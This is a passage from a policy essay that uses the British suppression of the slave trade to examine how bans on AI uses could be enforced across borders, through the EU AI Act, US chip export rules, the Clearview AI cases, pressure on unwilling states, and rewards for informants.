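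The comparison with ships that flew no flag is weaker. A ship without a flag gave up its government's protection, and a warship could board it. A server with an unknown operator still stands in some country's territory, and a foreign inspector needs that country's permission to enter the building, so the operator avoids responsibility without losing protection.

On paper, the EU's bans apply even to someone using a model that has no responsible provider. The AI Act exempts much free and open-source software, but not for banned practices. The telemarketing company is a deployer whatever model it downloads, and if it built the scoring tool itself, it is probably the provider too.

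Governments could also penalise anonymity, as Britain did in 1845, when its admiralty court in Sierra Leone condemned ten ships in the Brazilian trade that had no proof of nationality. A modern law might require data centres to suspend any customer who refuses to prove their identity. The rule would catch careless offenders, but others would hire someone to sign the contract for them, much as slavers hired American captains.

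### When EU law covers a foreign system

The AI Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based, and to any deployer established or located in the EU. It also applies to providers and deployers in other countries if the system's output is used in the EU. Without the rule on output, a European company could send its data abroad, pay a contractor to run a banned system and receive only the results.

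Renting a server in another country does not improve the telemarketing company's legal position, because the company is still in Denmark. It may even make that position worse, since EU privacy law restricts sending recordings of the agents abroad. Setting up a foreign subsidiary to score the calls wouldn't help either. If the subsidiary sends the scores to supervisors in Denmark, the ban covers both companies because the supervisors are using the output in the Union.

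A more careful company might have a manager abroad read the scores and send only the finished shift roster to Denmark. The Danish agency could reply that the roster is how the company uses the scores. The agency ought to win, because otherwise anyone could avoid the rule by adding one step. A foreign contractor might have a better defence. The Act's preamble refers to output intended for use in the Union, and the contractor could say it never knew where its customer would use the scores.

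The company would probably escape the ban if it moved the whole call centre outside the EU. If all the agents and supervisors worked there, the scores would stay there too, even if every customer was Danish. The workers in Denmark would not have their emotions scored, but they would lose their jobs to workers abroad whose emotions were scored.

### Headquarters and parent companies

American export controls use a test closer to Palmerston's. Sellers need a licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to supply advanced AI chips to a company if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* traces this requirement to November 2023 and explains that the buyer's own location makes no difference. A seller needs a licence to supply a Chinese company's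 subsidiary in Malaysia, just as it would to supply the parent.

The government's enforcement was unclear, although the test is clear enough. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of chip rules that the Biden administration had issued that January. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that this created an opening. It is uncertain whether Chinese AI companies then used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to get advanced Nvidia chips without the necessary licences.

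On 31 May 2026 BIS said in guidance that the 2023 requirement had remained in force throughout. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the guidance let "bona fide" operators of data centres keep using the chips they already had, but did not define "bona fide". An operator that had bought chips during the confusion therefore could not be sure whether it was allowed to keep using them.

Governments can also bargain such tests away. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms in which those companies held at least half the shares. About six weeks later, it suspended this "Affiliates Rule" until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). In return, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, China agreed to suspend new export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that many electronics makers need, and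 to license exports of several other materials.

### Renting chips through a third country

A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips may still be able to rent them from a data centre in, say, Malaysia. If a Malaysian firm owns the data centre, a test based on the buyer's headquarters does not prevent this, because the firm that bought the chips is Malaysian.

In November 2026 the United States introduced a rule for this situation, effective from the 19th. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works.

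A chip seller anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The limit is 12 million units on the scale American regulators use to rate chips, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each.

BIS anticipated several ways round the rule. If data centres share work over a network as one system, the operator has to add their chips together, so it can't stay below the limit by spreading them over several buildings. The rule also covers chips whose use changes after the sale, as when an operator buys them for local customers and later rents them to Chinese customers. It still applies to American chips built into a foreign machine, however small a part of the machine they are.

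Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat gives the United States power over companies it could not otherwise compel. American officials cannot freely enter a Malaysian data centre, and its owner may have no property in the United States. But the owner will want to buy the next generation of chips, and nearly all the best ones depend on American technology.

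The method would need large changes before it could stop banned uses. A data centre can usually find out from company records where a customer has its headquarters. Finding out whether the customer is scoring emotions is much harder, especially if the data centre only rents out the chips. The limit of 760 H100s is also far above the telemarketing company's single chip and the image service's 35.

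The EU does not control the supply of chips the way the United States does. It could put pressure on chip factories through ASML, but cutting one off because of a single call centre's software would be grossly disproportionate, and the factory would have no way to stop the call centre.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, has shown how much a business can do to people in Europe without an office there. Its programs search the public internet for pictures of faces and copy them into a database, as the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025) explains. A police officer can then upload a photograph of an unknown person and look for matches. The AI Act now bans building face databases through such indiscriminate collection, but European regulators had already acted against Clearview under privacy law.

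France, Greece and Italy each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million the next year because the company had not complied, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The fines total about €96 million, and Clearview does not appear to have paid any of them.

Britain fined Clearview £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice in May 2022. In this case Clearview went to court, and it won the first round in October 2023. According to DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025), the tribunal found that Clearview worked only for police and national security agencies outside the UK and the EU, and for their contractors. The tribunal therefore concluded that the privacy laws did not apply.

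The Upper Tribunal disagreed on 6 October 2025. British privacy law covers a foreign company if its handling of personal data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. The judges ruled that Clearview's work met this test and that serving foreign governments did not exempt it, according to *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), a statement from the ICO, the British privacy regulator. They sent the case back to the first tribunal to decide whether the fine and the notice were justified.

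Clearview then appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case over three days from 19 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three questions before the court, as the campaign group Privacy International described them:

- Does Clearview itself monitor people in the UK? If so, it loses.
- If only its customers do the monitoring, is Clearview's work closely enough related to theirs for the law to apply?
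- If it is, does Clearview still escape because the customers are foreign governments?

Privacy International argued that only governments, not their private contractors, can claim state immunity. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports Clearview's argument that, apart from the fine, an order to delete data could end its business. No judgment had appeared by early December. Even if the regulator wins, the first tribunal still has to consider the fine, more than four years after the regulator imposed it.

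In December 2026 Alberta's Court of Appeal also found that Clearview had broken the province's privacy law, following similar decisions in Quebec and British Columbia earlier in the year (Mach, 2026, *Alberta Court of Appeal rules Clearview AI breached privacy law*). These rulings make it harder for Clearview to argue that the laws do not cover it, but they do not ensure that it will obey them.

The AI Act might not cover Clearview's current business, although the company's database is the obvious example of what the Act forbids. The privacy laws apply depending on whose data a company handles, but the Act's rules for foreign companies depend mainly on where they sell a system and where people use its output. If Clearview collects a Dane's photograph from the internet and shows it only to a police officer in Texas, it has arguably sold nothing in the EU, and no one there has used its output.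 Lawmakers could close this gap by extending the ban to cover databases that include people in the EU, as privacy law already does.

### Enforcing a fine with nothing to seize

A European regulator cannot easily get an American court to collect its fine. A well-known source of the American rule against doing so is the *Antelope*, an 1825 slave-trade case in which Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that "the courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". So Clearview could ignore the fines as long as it kept its money and staff in the United States.

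Clearview has been more responsive to American courts. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit in Illinois by agreeing not to sell access to its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. Even there, compensation has been slow. A separate settlement would have given the people in the database a share in the company's future value instead of cash. A federal appeals court threw out that settlement in July 2026, partly because the lawyers had not properly represented everyone affected (Bilyk, 2026, *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say*).

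European law has had more effect on Clearview's potential customers. In 2021 Sweden's privacy regulator fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor for using the service, and by 2023 the British tribunal found that Clearview had no clients in the UK or the EU. Europeans are therefore fairly well protected from having their own police search the database, but not from being included in it.

A regulator may also be able to pressure a company's managers. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its executives. If prosecutors brought charges and won, the executives could risk arrest whenever they travelled to Europe. That would matter to anyone with business or family there, but someone who never intends to visit could ignore it.

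A rule based on effects can work even if the offender has no local assets, provided the offender wants something the regulator can withhold, such as customers, chips or freedom to travel. A big American software company usually wants all three and will normally obey or leave the market. The telemarketing company cannot leave without giving up its Danish office, so the agency can fine it no matter where the server is.

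The image service is the hardest to deal with. Suppose its operators live abroad, hide their names and take payment in cryptocurrency. EU law clearly applies if people in Europe use the service, so the regulator would have no trouble with the question of whether the law applies, which judges in the Clearview case have considered for years. But to enforce a ruling, the regulator would need help from the government of the country where the operators live. Palmerston's judges did not need such help, because the navy had already brought a ship into harbour by the time they decided it was really Brazilian or Spanish.

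## Bringing in states that refuse

To stop the image service, a regulator needs help from the country where the service's operators live, and that country's government may refuse. Portugal, Brazil and the United States all refused Britain's requests for help against the slave trade. Britain used force against Portugal and Brazil, but it had to wait about forty years for the United States to agree, until the Americans wanted something in return.

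By the late 1820s few governments defended the slave trade in public. Kaufmann and Pape point out in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) that nearly all the Atlantic states had agreed in principle to end it, but at first none would accept terms that could keep slavers from using its flag. Martinez thinks the most serious weakness of the treaty system was that Spain, Portugal and Brazil would not enforce their own bans. They usually answered British complaints with small gestures. When Britain protested that the Portuguese consul in Havana was giving papers to slave ships, Portugal dismissed him and cancelled the papers, but a growing share of the trade sailed under its flag.

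### Portugal, 1839 to 1842

In the late 1830s Portugal turned down a treaty with an equipment clause, partly because the treaty had no end date. Britain then went back to the treaty of 1817, which let Portuguese ships carry captives only between Portugal's own possessions south of the equator. Portugal had no colonies left in the Americas after Brazil became independent, so Britain argued that every transatlantic slaving voyage under the Portuguese flag was illegal. It also claimed that Portugal had broken its promises, and that this entitled Britain to enforce them by any means necessary.

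Palmerston knew the argument was debatable. He wrote privately that if Portugal declared war, "so much the better", because "there are several of her colonies which would suit us remarkably well".

The House of Lords rejected Palmerston's first bill in 1839. The Duke of Wellington and others objected that Parliament would be taking the country to the brink of war, a decision that belonged to the Crown. Ministers answered by having the Crown order the seizures first and then asking Parliament to protect the naval officers from lawsuits. The resulting law, known as Palmerston's Act, sent captured Portuguese slavers to British admiralty courts. This was the weakest part of Britain's legal case because the treaty of 1817, even if Britain had read it correctly, promised the owners a court with a Portuguese judge.

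Portugal called the act "a flagrant violation of international law" but did not go to war. In 1842, after three years of seizures, it accepted the equipment clause in a new treaty, which also set up more mixed commissions and let them hold crews for trial in their home country. Martinez finds that Portugal then began prosecuting some of these crews in earnest, and that its own warships caught more slavers off Africa. Witnesses told Parliament in 1848 that the Portuguese had been making a serious effort to suppress the trade for several years, though they disagreed about how well it worked.

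### Brazil, 1845 to 1853

Britain's treaty with Brazil allowed the mixed commissions to operate for only fifteen years after Brazil's ban took effect in 1830. That period ended in March 1845, and Brazil refused to renew the arrangement. It said it would suppress the trade under its own laws, which it had barely enforced.

Britain found another argument in an 1826 treaty in which Brazil had agreed to treat slave trading as piracy. Any country may seize pirates, so Britain claimed that it could seize Brazilian slavers and try them in its own courts. In August 1845 Parliament put this claim into law with Aberdeen's Act, named after the foreign secretary. Martinez calls this reading of the treaty "somewhat debatable" too. Sir William Scott had ruled in *Le Louis* that slave trading was not piracy under the general law of nations, and it is not obvious that a treaty between two governments could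 change that or give one of them power to try the other's citizens.

In the first half of 1848, the British court on St Helena heard 33 cases, 19 involving Brazilian ships and the rest ships without papers. But the trade still grew, partly because Parliament had stopped charging higher duties on foreign sugar than on sugar from British colonies in 1846. British shoppers then bought more sugar from Brazil and Cuba, whose planters wanted more slaves to grow it. Kaufmann and Pape report that by the late 1840s slavers were taking more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, almost as many as at the trade's peak in the 1780s.

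In June 1850 the British navy went further and attacked slave ships in Brazil's territorial waters and harbours. Its crews burned ships and onshore slave depots, and chased slavers inland. One warship exchanged fire with a Brazilian fort. Brazil could not sustain a war with Britain, which did not want to lose its Brazilian trade.

That September Brazil passed a new law against the trade, and this time the government policed the landing and sale of captives. Imports fell from more than 30,000 people in 1850 to 5,000 in 1851 and none in 1853. One of the last known slavers to reach Brazil, the *Mary E. Smith*, sailed in 1855 after its owners illegally fitted it out in Boston. The crew could not find anywhere to land the 400 captives and began to run out of food and water. A Brazilian warship captured the vessel.

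### Force and opinion in Brazil

Historians disagree about how much of this was Britain's doing. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80% of the Atlantic trade, and describe Brazil as acting under British coercion. Martinez gives more weight to Brazilian opinion, which had been turning against the trade for some years before the attacks. She thinks Brazil's leaders saw ending the trade themselves as the only way to save face, and concludes that neither force nor international law would have been enough alone. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* is more critical of the campaign. It recommends that liberals use force sparingly and look for alternatives, though it warns that these are unlikely to be easy either.

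The timing suggests the attacks mattered a great deal. Five years of captures at sea had not reduced imports, but Brazil passed its law within three months of the raids on its harbours. Force is a weaker explanation for why the law worked. Brazil had ignored its earlier ban for twenty years, and it could have ignored this one once the warships left. Fear that they would return must have helped. But Brazilian officials still had to watch the beaches and arrest people, and they would probably have done this badly if most influential Brazilians had supported the trade.

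### The United States, 1824 to 1862

Britain could not treat the United States this way. In 1824 the two governments negotiated a treaty that would have let each search the other's ships, but the US Senate changed the terms and Britain rejected the changes. Many Americans suspected that Britain was using the slave patrols as an excuse to control ocean trade.

In 1841 Britain claimed a narrower "right of visit", under which its officers would board a ship flying the American flag only to check that it was entitled to do so. The American reaction was so fierce that people feared war, and Britain backed down. The Webster–Ashburton Treaty of 1842 instead committed each country to keep a squadron off Africa with at least eighty guns and to enforce its own laws. This allowed the United States to join the campaign without accepting foreign searches, but it did little to stop slavers from using the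 American flag. Britain tried searches again near Cuba in 1858, but withdrew when the angry American response raised fears that the United States might seize the island.

The Civil War changed the American government's position. Lincoln's administration thought the slave trade was immoral, and it also had a pressing reason to please Britain. The Federal Judicial Center's *Mixed Slave-Trade Courts, 1862-1870* explains that the administration feared Britain would side with the Confederacy to regain its supply of cotton. When British diplomats proposed a search treaty in March 1862, Secretary of State William Seward asked only that the United States appear to have proposed it. The two sides wrote a fake exchange of letters to give that impression, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously.

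Under the *Treaty between United States and Great Britain*, either navy could search the other country's merchant ships within 200 miles of the African coast south of the 32nd parallel north, and within thirty leagues of Cuba. Neither could search in the other's territorial waters. Mixed courts would sit in New York, Sierra Leone and Cape Town, and the treaty included an equipment clause. After ten years either country could withdraw on a year's notice. The geographic limits and the right to withdraw probably made the treaty easier for Americans to accept.

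The courts never heard a case, though the judges drew salaries until 1870. Martinez attributes the lack of cases largely to slavers giving up the American flag once it no longer protected them. The end of slavery in the United States also made a revival of the trade there very unlikely.

France was another country that Britain could not coerce. It had allowed searches since 1831, but in the 1840s French newspapers regularly attacked Britain's motives, and in 1845 Britain had to agree to suspend the arrangement. Britain could force weak countries to join, but stronger ones joined only when it suited them.

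### What the campaign cost Britain

The estimate that the campaign cost nearly two percent of national income a year comes from Kaufmann and Pape. Their exact figure is 1.78%, and they divide it up as follows:

| Source of loss | Share of national income, yearly average |
|---|---|
| The slave trade itself, including supplies to slavers | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
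| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners after 1833 | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Ships, courts and diplomacy | 0.05% |

The items add up to 1.95%, not 1.78%. The difference equals the figure for exports to West Africa, so the total may leave that line out.

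Most of the economic cost to Britain came from its own decisions to give up the slave trade and then slavery while its rivals kept both. Making other countries stop cost only 0.05% of national income a year, about a thirty-sixth of the total. That figure understates the burden, because about 5,000 British people died in the campaign, mostly of disease. The number of ships off West Africa rose from fewer than ten before 1835 to about thirty after 1844, and at the peak all the patrols together occupied as much as a quarter of the navy.

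Some members of Parliament thought the campaign wasn't worth continuing. William Hutt, a leading critic, asked in 1845 how the British would feel if American or Russian warships hunted down and destroyed British smugglers' boats. Some Quaker abolitionists also wanted to withdraw the ships, because they opposed all use of force. In March 1850 the House of Commons voted by 232 to 154 to keep the patrols. If 40 members had switched sides, the navy might have left before its most successful action, the attacks on Brazil's harbours three months later.

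### Why Britain kept going

Kaufmann and Pape find the main explanation in British elections. The most committed abolitionists were Dissenters, Protestants such as Methodists and Baptists who did not belong to the Church of England. Many believed that God punished whole nations for their sins, so they thought ending slavery was worth almost any sacrifice. After 1832 Dissenters made up about 21% of voters, and the gap between the two main parties from 1835 to 1857 was never more than 16% of the vote, so neither party could safely ignore them. In 1841 the government tried to lower the duty on foreign sugar, much of it grown by slaves. Largely for that reason, 33 of its own members deserted it, and it fell.

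Habit helped too, as the Foreign Office had a Slave Trade Department from 1821 and ministers came to feel that failure would damage Britain's prestige. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes Gwee and Tan's study of the votes on ending the patrols, which found that politicians supported the patrols mainly for ideological reasons. This fits reasonably well with the electoral explanation, because a politician could oppose the slave trade on principle and also need the votes of people who did.

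A government would need similar support at home to enforce a ban on AI uses abroad for decades. A ban on tools that make child sexual abuse material might attract that support, because voters of all parties detest them. But it is hard to imagine many people basing their vote on whether a call centre in another country scores its agents' emotions.

### Who could press unwilling states on AI

The United States has the strongest tool, its control over the supply of advanced chips. The image service needs only 35 chips and probably has them already, so cutting off its supply would do little. But Washington could make a country's future chip licences depend on arresting a few operators, and a country that hopes to attract billions of dollars in data centres would have good reason to comply. This assumes that Washington wants to enforce the ban and that the country cannot get good enough chips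 from China instead.

The EU has less control over chips but a large market, which it already uses to put pressure on other governments. Since 2010 it has been able to ban fish imports from countries that fail to police their fishing boats. It banned fish imports from Sri Lanka in 2015 and lifted the ban in 2016 after the country tightened its controls. The EU could treat countries that shelter banned AI services similarly, for example by restricting their cloud companies' business in Europe. A country with no such companies would have little to lose, and a country that has them might challenge the restrictions under trade law.

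Countries with little power of their own could act together. In 2025 the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* publicised a call for mid-sized economies to cooperate on building advanced models. It warned that countries with neither such models nor the hardware to train them would have to choose "between dependence and weakness". Those countries would also struggle to put pressure on others.

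Offering a state something can be cheaper than threatening it, as Britain found when it paid Spain £400,000. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants at a November summit in Barbados proposed shared regional pools of chips to give countries a basic level of computing power. They did not suggest conditions, but donors could ask recipients to preserve evidence and allow inspections. A government could probably defend these terms at home more easily than giving in to threats.

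Nobody can force the United States or China to cooperate, so each would have to agree to restrain itself if the other did. The treaty of 1862 is a more useful model than the acts of 1839 and 1845. It was narrow, let either side leave after ten years, and came when one side badly wanted the other's goodwill. The two countries might start with AI tools for child sexual abuse material, since both already criminalise the material. If each promised only to prosecute offenders on its own territory, they would repeat the weakness of the 1842 agreement, in which neither side could act when the other did nothing. Letting each country request evidence from the other and get an answer by a deadline would be a modest improvement.

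### Where cooperation stands

Governments have recently signed several declarations on AI, but none creates anything like a right of search. The most prominent is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives its text, which concerns the most capable models, known as frontier models. The signers promise to develop common methods for testing these models, publish non-sensitive results and share warnings of serious incidents. Developers also promise to be able to shut down models within their control.

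The Dutch list has nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and adding Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks effective means of enforcement.

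The Paris Call would do little about the image service even if everyone signed it, because a developer cannot shut down a model that other people have already downloaded. The text only has developers "acknowledge the risk" of people removing a model's safeguards. In the same week, dozens of countries signed a separate French-led declaration on protecting children from AI, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). That declaration is closer to a subject governments already agree on, and might be a better starting point for a treaty about banned uses.

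On 23 November, at the summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods to verify risks and that AI companies must be accountable, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

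The United States seems unlikely to lead this effort. In September President Trump brought together technology executives, who signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). China's position is less clear. It was one of 58 countries that signed an earlier declaration on open and ethical AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign (The Brussels Times, *Paris Summit*, 2025). Britain has since signed the Paris Call, but China has not.

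Britain pressed for a universal ban at the peace negotiations in Vienna in 1814 and 1815, but won vague promises and few useful concessions. By 1818 it had search treaties with three countries, because it negotiated with each separately and paid two of them. Governments that want to enforce AI bans could likewise start with the few countries that host the most offenders instead of waiting for a worldwide agreement.

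### The objection that coercion is self-serving

Weaker countries often suspect that a powerful one is using a moral cause to help itself. In 1848 a Brazilian who had worked as a doctor on slave ships told Parliament that some of his countrymen thought the campaign "wild and impracticable", and others thought Britain wanted to "check the rising prosperity of Brazil". The Americans and French had similar suspicions about control of the seas. Palmerston's letter about Portugal's colonies would have seemed to confirm such suspicions if it had been public. When Britain arranged to move freed people from Cuba and Brazil to its own colonies, critics accused it of wanting their labour.

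Kaufmann and Pape reply that Britain lost far more than it gained. Its colonies' share of world sugar production fell from 55% in 1805 to 15% by 1850, and its new naval bases in West Africa had almost no use beyond the patrols. West Indian planters did want to cut off their rivals' supply of slaves, but by the late 1830s they had no political influence, and cutting off that supply would have raised sugar prices for most British people. This is good evidence that profit was not the main motive, though it would not have reassured Brazilians who had just watched British sailors burn ships in their harbour.

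People would have better reason to suspect a leading AI power. The United States already uses chip controls to hold back China, so if it also used them against a banned AI use, other countries would ask which purpose came first. The EU would face accusations of protecting European companies, because many of the biggest AI companies are American. It can fairly answer that it banned these uses at home first. But it still lets European companies export AI systems that they cannot legally sell in Europe, much as Britain fought the slave trade while buying slave-grown sugar. Ending those exports would probably cost the EU little and would make its demands on other countries more credible.

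A shared ban also makes pressure easier to justify. Martinez argues that the treaties gave British force legitimacy it would otherwise have lacked, because governments that had condemned the slave trade could hardly defend the trade openly. A country that has outlawed AI tools for making child sexual abuse material would likewise find it hard to defend sheltering people who sell them. But if a country has never agreed to ban emotion scoring at work, it could reasonably reject EU pressure to do so.

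## Paying and protecting informants

A foreign government that agrees to help can act only once somebody tells it where to look. At the telemarketing company, any supervisor who reads the scores every evening can easily see what an inspector would struggle to find. The supervisor could also tell the Danish agency who ordered the software and which spreadsheet to copy before anyone deletes it.

One such report identifies the company, gives a judge grounds for a search and supplies much of the proof. Scher and Thiergart thought that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews were likely to be effective and could be used to check a wide range of claims about AI. But they were considering big projects, where many people would know about a violation. At the telemarketing company, perhaps five people know about the scores. The agency needs one of them to come forward, and each could lose their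 job for doing so.

### Informers under American law

After the United States banned slave imports in 1808, smugglers brought captives in through Spanish Florida and Texas. Once ashore, the captives were hard to distinguish from people whom Americans held in slavery legally. Du Bois quotes Bullock, a customs collector who reported in May 1817 that traders were taking Africans into Georgia from Amelia Island, just across the Florida border. Bullock wanted the legislature to pay informers, because as things stood "no citizen will take the trouble of searching for and detecting the slaves".

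Some local laws already paid informers, but appallingly, the reward came from selling the smuggled Africans as slaves. Under an 1815 law for the Alabama–Mississippi Territory, officials auctioned the victims and gave half the proceeds to the informer or the customs collector. North Carolina adopted a similar law in 1816 and paid the informer a fifth.

In April 1818 the U.S. Congress offered informers half of all fines and forfeitures, provided they sued the offender themselves and won. Anyone who bought or held an illegally imported person owed $1,000, so the informer could earn $500 for each. The act also shifted part of the burden of proof to defendants, who had to show either that the person had arrived at least five years earlier or that they themselves had not broken the law.

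Du Bois calls the act a failure from the start. Three members of Congress estimated in 1819 that smugglers were bringing in 13,000 to 15,000 people a year, while official reports for 1818 to 1820 recorded perhaps 350 in all. Even if the members' guesses were ten times too high, officials missed most of the smuggling.

The main problems were the danger to informers and the poor chance of being paid, rather than the size of the reward, since $500 was more than a labourer earned in a year. An informer had to sue in public, in a district where many of his neighbours wanted to buy the captives. Three months after the act passed, an official wrote of one informer that he "will have to leave that part of the country to save his life". An informer's half of the forfeiture also depended on officials who seldom did their part. In January 1819 the Treasury's register reported that he could find no sign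 in his records of any forfeiture under the 1807 ban.

In March 1819 the U.S. Congress fixed some of these problems. An informer now only had to go to the district attorney, who was obliged to prosecute. If a jury agreed that the captives had been brought in illegally, the Treasury paid the informer $50 for each person the marshal took into custody, on top of the share of any penalties. The informer would receive this money even if the offender had none. The act did nothing to protect informers from their neighbours, who could also sit on the jury.

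The same act gave naval crews $25 for each captive they delivered and half the value of the ship, but the government could take years to pay. In 1818 Lieutenant McKeever of the US Navy captured two schooners, the *Louisa* and the *Marino*, carrying captives from Havana. A court condemned the ships in 1822, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1824. McKeever was still petitioning Congress for his prize money of $4,415.15 in 1826, and Congress passed an act for his relief only in February 1827, nearly nine years after the capture.

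### British prize money

Britain relied mainly on its navy and paid the crews for each captive they freed. The UK Parliament's *An Act for the Abolition of the Slave Trade* set the first rates in 1807, at up to £40 for a man, £30 for a woman and £10 for a child if the ship was a prize of war, and about half as much for other naval seizures. It also paid people outside the navy who informed on an offender and prosecuted the case, and let them claim half of a £100 penalty for each captive, but only if the offender paid it.

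Parliament cut the rates in 1824 (pdavis.nl has a copy of the act) and again in 1830 with *An Act to reduce the Rate of Bounties*. These laws set no bounty for an empty ship until 1838. The table leaves out the higher rates for prizes of war.

| Act | Naval crew, per captive | Other informers, per captive | Bounty for an empty ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1807 | £20 man, £15 woman, £5 child | £13 man, £10 woman, £3 child | None |
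| 1824 | £10 | £7 10s | None |
| 1830 | £5 | £5 | None |
| 1838 | £5, or £4 per ton of the ship if that was more | £5 | £4 per ton |

Paying per captive gave naval officers a reason to let a slave ship load before they captured it. In early 1838 a member of the House of Lords accused them of doing this out of a thirst for "blood money". Hansard records the reply of Captain Pechell, a naval officer, in the Commons on 1 March. He said the navy had captured thirty ships since January 1836, when the equipment clause with Spain took effect off Africa, and nineteen of them were empty. The naval crews had received nothing for the empty ones. One warship, the *Charybdis*, took six empty ships and one with 449 captives in about a year. At £5 per captive, the loaded ship was worth £2,245 before deductions for a naval hospital, the admiral, agents and Treasury fees.

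Pechell's figures show that many officers did their duty without pay, but not how many empty ships other officers let pass. The accusation was also partly unfair, because the treaties had often forced officers to wait, and still did with Portuguese ships.

Pechell asked the government to pay for empty ships, and in July 1838 Parliament agreed. According to pdavis.nl, the new act gave crews £4 per ton for an empty ship, and a further £1 10s per ton for any ship, loaded or empty, that the authorities broke up. For a 150-ton slaver that was broken up, the crew would receive £825 if it was empty and £2,225 if it carried 400 captives, about the average at the time. The gap had narrowed a great deal, but crews could still earn nearly three times as much by waiting for a slaver to load its captives, provided it didn't get away. An 1873 act, reproduced in the Irish Statute Book, kept the same basic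 rates of £5 per captive or £4 per ton.

A reward for reporting a banned AI use could go wrong in the same way. If it grows with the number of victims or the size of the fine, an employee who discovers the emotion scores in January might earn more by waiting until December to report them. A reward scheme should therefore pay less to people who delay without a good reason, or pay a fixed amount for an early report.

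### Emilio Sanchez in New York

By the 1850s a group of about a dozen traders, known as the Portuguese Company, was sending slave ships to Africa from New York. The British consul there, Edward Archibald, could learn little about them, and thought it "worse than useless" to tell the local authorities what he did learn, because several officials took bribes. Britain had paid spies in Brazil and Cuba for years, so in 1859 Archibald hired one in New York.

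Emilio Sanchez was a Cuban-born sugar importer who worked among the traders and had lost money on one of their voyages. According to Smithsonian magazine's *How a Cuban Spy Sabotaged New York’s Thriving, Illicit Slave Trade*, he chatted with sailors and ship repairers on the docks, read a dozen newspapers for sailing dates and had his brother write to him from Cuba. He then sent Archibald the names and owners of suspected ships, often in code and always unsigned. The letters took about ten weeks to travel by steamer to London and on to the squadron off the Congo. Slavers were usually slower, so a warship could be waiting with a description when they arrived.

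Sanchez reported on four in every five slaving voyages that crossed the Atlantic during his three years as a spy. The navy used his information to intercept about thirty ships, which Smithsonian magazine estimates kept slave traders from shipping about 20,000 Africans to the Americas. Britain sent many of the people the navy found on board to its Caribbean colonies as indentured labourers rather than home.

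For this he earned £400 a year plus a bonus for captures. His basic pay over three years came to about £1,200, the head money a naval crew would have received for 240 captives. Britain got good value from him, even allowing for bonuses and the cost of the warships that acted on his letters. It nevertheless refused to pay him everything it owed and dropped him in 1862, once American policy had changed. He had risked his life and deserved better, and a government that wants more informants should worry that such treatment will deter them.

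Historians disagree about how much difference Sanchez made. John Harris tells his story in *The Last Slave Ships*, and the Civil War Monitor's reviewer concludes that Sanchez had only a minor effect on suppressing the trade. The Gotham Center's *John Harris's The Last Slave Ships* criticizes the book for calling him the most important informant in the history of the trade and, a few pages later, a failure. Both descriptions are defensible, because his information was excellent but the navy could not catch every ship he named, and the British usually left captured traders on the African coast because they could not try them and did not trust American courts to do so. A European regulator with a source inside the image service would face a similar problem if the operators' own government refused to arrest them.

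### Angry employees and leniency

Some insiders informed without being promised money. After the slaver *Julia Moulton* landed its captives in Cuba, its captain returned to New York without paying the first mate, who went to the district attorney. According to The New York Review of Books, the captain was sentenced to two years in prison, and most of what historians know about the voyage comes from his trial.

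The mate had helped commit the crime, as useful informants often have. Britain's *Slave Trade Act, 1824*, as published in the Irish Statute Book, let a petty officer, seaman or servant who had worked on a slave ship escape punishment by informing on its owner or senior officers within two years and giving evidence on oath. Owners and captains were excluded, so they could not escape punishment by informing on a deckhand.

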